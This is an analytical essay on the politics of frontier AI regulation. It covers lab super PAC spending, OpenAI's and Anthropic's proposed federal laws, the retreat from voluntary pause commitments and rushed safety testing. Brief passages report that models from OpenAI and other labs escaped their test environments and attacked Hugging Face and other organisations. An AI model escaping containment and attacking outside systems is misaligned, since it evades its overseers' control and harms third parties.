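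The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Nationally, Fortune (2026) counted nearly $28 million from groups in favor of regulation by late June, compared with $22 million from groups like Leading the Future.

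After New York, both sides became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By November they had spent $79 million across 68 seats, and Leading the Future had lost its biggest general-election bet, a Senate race in South Carolina. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

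OpenAI's own position is unclear. On June 1 it published a statement distancing itself from Leading the Future. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say", and that the Brockmans had given $25 million. Staff had complained about the connection at a tense meeting in May. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter the network their president funds. Executives' private donations, whether Brockman's or Amodei's, aren't company policy. Still, in the same month that OpenAI named the RAISE Act as a foundation for federal law, its president's money was helping to defeat one of the legislators who wrote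 the act.

*Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta put $65 million into its own political groups and took back $25 million of it in October. Google and Meta also spent heavily in California, where technology interests put tens of millions of dollars into races that could decide the future of AI regulation, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

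Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to groups tied to the industry. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, treats both networks of groups as parts of one operation. This obscures a real disagreement between them about regulation, but donors to both stand to profit from AI, and voters with no stake in the industry had no comparable fund.

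### Two proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal legislation, eight days apart. OpenAI's plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figures |
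| Who tests | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator | CAISI before public release, once it has the capacity, plus certified outside assessors and annual audits |
| Who can block a release | A government agency, directly or through the courts | Nobody but the developer |
| What states lose | Nothing, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal, and then only the functions it takes over | The power to regulate the same frontier safety risks |

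Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would test a model and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) concluded that automatic permission makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one, and that the evaluation would bind least when the agency was busiest. She suggested a time-limited extension instead. A draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year in funding for CAISI, which is what Anthropic took in every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

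Khan also worried that preemption could remove state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can override state laws with a single sentence, but reliable tests for risks such as loss of control may take years to develop. OpenAI did write that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework in place, so the danger is that Congress might enact preemption first, and that OpenAI might not object to getting the part it wants early.

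Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) is stronger, but it sets out a range of options rather than a simple government power to block dangerous models. An agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option would require it to go to court for any of these. Anthropic added that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, so the least it would accept falls well short of a power to block models. The developer would choose its own evaluator, at least at first. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop for a lenient one and suggested random assignment in high-stakes cases.

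Each company also asked for things that would help its business. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier models that hadn't passed a recognized evaluation, which would be a hurdle for cheap foreign competitors. It also wanted legal certainty for labs that collaborate on safety. Anthropic wanted official channels for reporting distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's outputs. There are also security reasons for all of these requests.

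When Anthropic's plan came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described it as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That makes it bolder than OpenAI's plan and easier to propose, since a company risks little by asking for a law that won't pass.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

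The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. An early count by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, those are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their respective workforces. xAI was conspicuously absent.

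About 4% of staff signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of what most employees think. It is better evidence of the views of senior researchers, who can see unreleased models and presumably own shares that a slowdown would hurt. But signing carried little risk when the employer agreed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, thought the text understated the danger. The mild wording probably explains why so many people at rival companies could sign the same letter.

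### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why AI labs ask for rules is that the people running them are worried. Many of them talked about catastrophic risks long before they had products to protect, and the letter shows the same worry among their staff. But worry doesn't determine which rules they will support, because a lab that distrusts its rivals may oppose any rule that slows it down.

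A second possibility is that a lab wants the rule to bind its rivals as well as itself, as Alder and Birch did. The letter's wording fits this, and so does the September 2026 call for a slower pace, which rival chief executives endorsed within hours of one another. But a lab that intends to cheat would ask for the same rule, so a lab's attitude to inspections and penalties is better evidence of its intentions.

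Companies may also support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than themselves. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. It would explain support for expensive audits, or for restrictions on open-weight models, which undercut the leading labs' prices. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. In its reply, Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

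Finally, a company that expects regulation anyway may want to choose which rules it gets. A single mild federal law is easier to follow than dozens of state laws, some of them strict. OpenAI openly wants one standard, and a respectable public argument for this is that a small developer can't easily follow fifty rulebooks. But companies are suspected of wanting uniform rules much more than they want the safety standard itself.

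These motives can coexist in one company and even in one person. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors. The bootleggers' support doesn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the laws were good.

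### Who pays for compliance

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and reports, whatever its size. Alder, now a giant, has revenue of $40 billion. Cedar, a start-up, has revenue of $100 million. Both keep 10% of revenue as profit before the rule. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Alder | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the rule | $4 billion | $10 million |
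| Profit if the rule covers everyone | $3.98 billion | −$10 million |
| Profit if firms under $500 million in revenue are exempt | $3.98 billion | $10 million |

The rule costs Alder half a percent of its profit and pushes Cedar into a loss. If Cedar closes and all its customers move to Alder, Alder gains $10 million a year at the same margin, which is less than the $20 million it spends on compliance. Supporting the rule to drive out competitors is profitable for Alder only if the rule closes rivals with more than $200 million in combined revenue, which could happen if there are many companies like Cedar.

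The exemption protects Cedar and removes Alder's gain, but it creates a problem for firms near the $500 million revenue threshold. A firm just below the threshold makes a profit of $50 million. If it grows just past the threshold, compliance costs cut its profit to $30 million, and it needs $700 million in revenue to make $50 million again. Some firms will stay small or sell themselves to a larger one. Khan made the same point about OpenAI's audits and evaluations, which she compared to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Since OpenAI left its threshold undefined, nobody can say how many firms would have to pay.

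Anthropic's threshold exempts a firm like Cedar, so the complaint that Anthropic's plan would crush start-ups is weak, except as it applies to start-ups that grow into frontier developers.

An exemption for small firms does not address differences between large ones. Suppose Alder already spends $18 million on this work by choice and Birch, which is just as big, spends nothing. The rule then costs Alder $2 million and Birch $20 million. Companies of this size would hardly notice either sum, but a delay would matter much more to them. A rule that holds back a release until the safeguards are ready delays the lab that has already finished them less than its rivals.

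### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Fewer mentioned the companies' social prestige or their influence on the media.

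The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. In public argument, "capture" more often refers to incumbents who want too much regulation, but a company can also capture policy by keeping a regulator weak. The study records informed opinion from a small group, so it can't show how far lobbying has changed any law. It does give reason to ask whether each of the two super PAC networks is capturing policy.

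David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, argues that the labs' requests lead to too much regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also called Amodei's plan of November 2026 regulatory capture. The best argument for his view is that frightening forecasts create a demand for rules, only a few labs know enough to help write them, and a new agency will have to hire from those labs. Khan, who doesn't share Sacks's support for deregulation in her commentary, gave a more detailed version of this argument. She said that whoever defines the test for a dangerous model decides what the law means, even if the law itself is neutral.

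Sacks's argument fits the details of Anthropic's plan less well. The plan's thresholds exempt most start-ups, and it would let states keep passing the laws he dislikes. The alternative he favors, light national rules, also has wealthy backers, including the investors who fund Leading the Future.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, comes from the opposite political side and concedes much more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require and can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share listing. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules the industry didn't write, and he doubts that outside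 evaluators can stay independent without such enforcement.

This is the more persuasive criticism, because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. It matches the case in which Alder pays $2 million and Birch pays $20 million. But Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked for an agency with the power to fine companies and stop releases. And the fact that a company already follows a safety practice is a poor reason not to require it of others, since any rule modeled on the most careful firm will favor that firm.

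Defenders of the labs can point to actions that a purely commercial strategy would avoid. Anthropic has argued against preemption, even though preemption would have spared it from dealing with many state governments. It also kept asking the administration for stronger regulation while fighting it in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a national security threat. Amodei's explanation for asking only for transparency before 2026 is also reasonable. He wrote that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and that detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. A skeptic will reply that weaker rules also suited a growing company, which is compatible with Amodei's explanation.

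### Rules that would cost the supporter more

Each explanation predicts different behavior once a company has a real choice between rules.

| Main motive | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Support some rules that cost it more than its rivals |
| Wanting rivals bound | Support inspections and penalties for everyone, but resist acting alone |
| Raising rivals' costs | Prefer rules it already meets, and oppose exemptions for smaller firms |
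| Heading off stricter rules | Support the mildest bill likely to pass, and make preemption a condition |

OpenAI's record fits the last row best. It opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, then called for a federal law that would build on the surviving state laws and replace them. The evaluator under that law couldn't block anything. The motive doesn't fully explain OpenAI's position, since it asked for a mandatory evaluation when the White House wanted a voluntary one. Google and Meta lobbied for the 2025 moratorium, which would have prevented state rules without creating a federal safety standard.

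Anthropic's position on preemption is evidence against that explanation for Anthropic, and its exemption for smaller firms suggests it isn't trying to crush start-ups. That leaves some mixture of concern, a wish to bind rivals, and an advantage over large competitors that have done less safety work. Musk's motives for supporting SB 1047 are equally unclear. The bill would have bound xAI, but it would also have slowed the companies xAI was then trying to catch.

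A lab's support for a rule is most informative when the rule would hurt that lab more than its rivals. A limit on training tends to preserve the current order, so it hurts the leader least. Support for such a limit is therefore more informative when it comes from a lab that is behind, such as Meta or xAI, than when it comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. A power to block dangerous releases is likely to affect the strongest model first, so support for it is more informative when it comes from a leading lab. Anthropic had one of the strongest models when it asked for that power.

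On June 12, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic complained at the time that the same standard would halt releases across the industry. That complaint is consistent with its framework, under which an agency may act only on listed violations and must treat equally capable models alike. A company that wanted its rivals restricted would also make this complaint if it were the only one restricted. Anthropic didn't withdraw its request for a blocking power, and in July it cited that request as a reason for giving Public First Action another $20 million.

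## What became of the safety promises labs made voluntarily?

Before they asked for laws, the labs made some promises together at a government's request, and each company wrote others into its own policies. Many of these promises are now two or three years old, which is old enough to assess them. The companies have generally kept the promises that required little sacrifice or made them look good. Their promises to pause, which could make them lose the lead, have fared worst.

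### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. The three-page text included no penalties and no way to check whether companies complied. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company could release another model as strong as GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it.

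*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

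| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Labeling AI-made images and sound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
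| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

Every signatory described its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed dangers, or that they shared non-public information with the government. The high score for labeling is misleading, because half of the signatories made no images or sound to label and received full marks by default.

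The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would score zero, and there are good reasons to keep quiet about security. The paper reports an average for weight security of 17% if Palantir scores zero and 23% if it gets full marks. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The study also has no baseline, so nobody can tell how much of this the companies would have done without promising anything.

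The labs in the closest race scored best, the opposite of what we would expect if competition simply drove safety down. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' trade association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The frontier labs may be more careful, or they may have more to write about and more people to write it. Some of the promises also made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models.

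### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had also signed the White House commitments, but xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai) were new. The Seoul promises were more specific than the White House ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

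The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a scorecard for the Seoul commitments. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. In the full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic ranked first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

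More than a year after the deadline, two Seoul signatories had not kept their simplest promise, to publish a full safety framework. Z.ai had published none, and the reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a complete one. xAI had a framework, but the reviewers found nothing in it that connected crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release.

The index is a set of expert opinions. Reviewers chose their own weights and judged companies against an absolute standard, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a broken promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, that several panelists share its concerns, and that only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.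 That may be true of some indicators, but a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety policy.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and some had made their promises depend on what competitors do. This is the most serious finding, and it is easier to check because it concerns written policies.

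### Clauses that depend on rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

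Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do much less good if only one company took them. Whether DeepMind adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. The safety index credits DeepMind with later extending the framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models, but recommends that it reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.

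Anthropic's policy also contained an escape clause when the company still promised to pause. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

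The argument that one more unprotected model adds little risk is correct for a single lab but fails when several labs rely on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack, and each further model adds one percentage point because criminals can already use the first. Five more labs could each truthfully call their own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 15%.

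OpenAI's clause at least requires a rival to have released something, whereas Anthropic's footnote required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold. Under the footnote, Alder and Birch could each lower its safeguards because of what it expected the other to do, before either had done anything wrong.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. The commitment that made it famous, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Under the more detailed May 2025 version, Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed the third level of security before that security was ready. It would replace a deployed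 model that lacked adequate safeguards with a weaker one and, in the worst case, delete a model's weights.

People outside Anthropic took the policy seriously, partly because its staff did. One critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

The promise was tested only lightly. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it later said the cost had been reasonable. That same month it narrowed the security standard for that level to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model. That is plausible, but the requirement didn't bind Anthropic tightly, since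 the company could change it in the month it took effect.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise altogether. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials ended after stronger models had already appeared.
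- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's spokespeople put more emphasis on rivals. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to *Business Insider*.

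Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes what replaced the promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind rivals.

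Two conditional promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
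| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The case people worry about most, a close race with one careless competitor, falls outside the first two rows. Leads at the frontier now tend to last only weeks, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that it was alone at the frontier. The second promise no longer applies if even one serious competitor is reckless, or is too secretive to provide strong evidence. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

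The new policy adds duties that apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and submit it to outside reviewers in some circumstances. These duties require Anthropic to explain the risks, but not to hold back a model because of them.

### What a conditional promise is worth

One view is that these clauses make the promise meaningless, because the company that made it decides whether the condition is met, usually on evidence that nobody else can see. One careless developer is enough to release all the others from their promises, and each of them can then cite the rest as justification. The index's reviewers said the changes moved the goalposts and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

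The other view is that a company can actually keep a conditional promise. A lab that would abandon an absolute promise under pressure does better to say so in advance, so that governments and the public can stop relying on that promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered the new policy close to giving up on hard commitments, but preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, weighed the value of honesty about a company's constraints against the risk that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A conditional promise can also restrain rivals, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game.

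Which view is right depends on the wording. OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's and requires the company to announce any change. Outsiders can check the announcement and have some chance of checking the safeguards, so the clause is still a promise, though a weak one. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't check what it believes. Little of the promise is left in a close race, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

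Still, the old promise was never as firm as its admirers thought, given the footnote and the edit of May 2025. Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model without a strong argument that the model is safe. That seriously weakens the promise, but it doesn't mean Anthropic plans to release models it knows are unsafe. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, therefore goes too far when he says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe".

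### Testing against a deadline

Most competitive pressure on safety probably affects schedules rather than written policies, and outsiders learn about it when employees talk to reporters. Almost all the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which may mean that OpenAI behaved worse than other labs or that its staff talk more.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with a new OpenAI model, while GPT-4's testers had six months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient,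 partly by automating it. But quick automated tests mainly detect what their designers thought to look for, and GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after months of trying.

On September 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The newspaper had seen the messages. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the article, says executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organizations.

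OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development. The reply appears in a Chinese summary of the article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. It doesn't contradict the emails, but they don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that some of their models left test environments and attacked other computers.

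The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI also followed its own framework that summer when doing so was expensive. In August it had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI announced tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of models' reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its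 first model to reach the level. The company could have argued that the evidence was ambiguous or used its clause about rivals, but it did neither. However, it acted under close public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it had already begun rewriting the framework.

### Rivalry, vagueness and neglect

To see which of these failures competition caused, it helps to ask whether a company with no rivals would have failed the same way.

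Many of the White House commitments would have had the same problems without competition. A company with no rivals would have been just as unsure what "protect children" required, and just as free to say nothing about its security. Wang and colleagues recommended precise wording, duties that fit each company's business, and a public report six months after signing. Those changes would fix much of the problem without any change in the market.

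Writing a policy takes very little work and gives rivals no advantage, so the missing frameworks at Z.ai and Mistral look like neglect. Some of OpenAI's security problems also look like neglect. Independent researchers told the *New York Times* that they had found ways to read employees' internal messages and users' chat logs, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Competition should have made OpenAI fix such holes quickly, since rivals could benefit from reading its messages. A company preoccupied with its next release may still overlook them, but this indirect effect of competition is hard to prove.

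Rushed testing is more likely to come from rivalry, because a month's delay costs much more when customers can go elsewhere. But the executives' reported answer was about releasing on time and did not mention a competitor, so it does not establish that rivalry was the cause. A monopoly also has launch dates, impatient investors and managers who dislike bad news, and engineers in industries with little competition have ignored warnings to stay on schedule.

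Anthropic's promise to pause is the clearest case of competition changing a safety promise, although two of the company's three reasons for the change don't involve competitors. Even without rivals, tests of dangerous capabilities would be ambiguous, and one company would struggle to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. But a lab without rivals could have waited for better tests and for the government's help. Anthropic changed the policy instead because it expected others to keep going. Blaming rivals is also convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, which Anthropic would have wanted even without them.

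## Can one lab raise safety standards by going first?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, but it still argues that one careful lab can improve the behavior of the others. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how it is supposed to work.

### How a practice spreads

When a lab adopts a safety practice before anyone requires it, some engineers choose to work there for that reason. When they accept a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The lab also publishes its safety techniques, which rivals can copy, and its analyses of risk, which help the public judge the whole industry.

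If recruits and customers care enough about safety, a lab profits from being careful whatever its rival does, as Alder did when hospitals refused to buy from careless labs. But the benefit has to be at least as large as the cost. A testing program that costs $5 million a year may pay for itself by attracting a few sought-after researchers. But if a month's delay cost Anthropic 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million at its third-quarter rate, which is a lot to recover through better hiring.

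Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggested that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz acknowledged that this mistake might do some good, but praise given for that reason is weaker evidence that engineers reward safety.

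Amodei admits that a lab has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as a race toward better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can get rivals to raise their standards from second place, though Amodei answers that this works less well. Nobody has measured how much a leading lab influences its rivals or speeds up the field, so the claim that Anthropic's leadership has reduced the overall risk rests mostly on judgment.

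### September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay proposing three steps to slow AI development:

- Labs would give independent evaluators access like that of employees.
- Companies and governments in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

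A lab can take only the first of these steps by itself, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

Musk said within hours that he agreed with Amodei. Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" the same day and wrote that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis had also publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

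Altman was already moving in the same direction before the essay appeared, so OpenAI's response within a day is weaker evidence of a race to the top than it seems. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he told staff in the week of the essay that the company might slow its most advanced work, and that he said in an interview the day before it appeared that he expected the leading labs to make a plan together. The labs were also reacting to the same events. Several companies' models had escaped from test environments that summer, and on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's example probably explains why OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in particular, but it explains much less of the wider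 agreement to slow down.

By December the companies had done very different amounts.

| Company | Reply or commitment on September 12 | Action by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators whatever others did | Embedded evaluators; delayed training its next model; held back some releases |
| OpenAI | Promised to match the evaluators, without giving a date | Paused training for a second time; canceled GPT-6.1 Astra; signed the White House accord |
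| Google DeepMind | Agreed that the pace should slow | Google signed the White House accord |
| xAI | Agreed that the pace should slow | Signed the White House accord |

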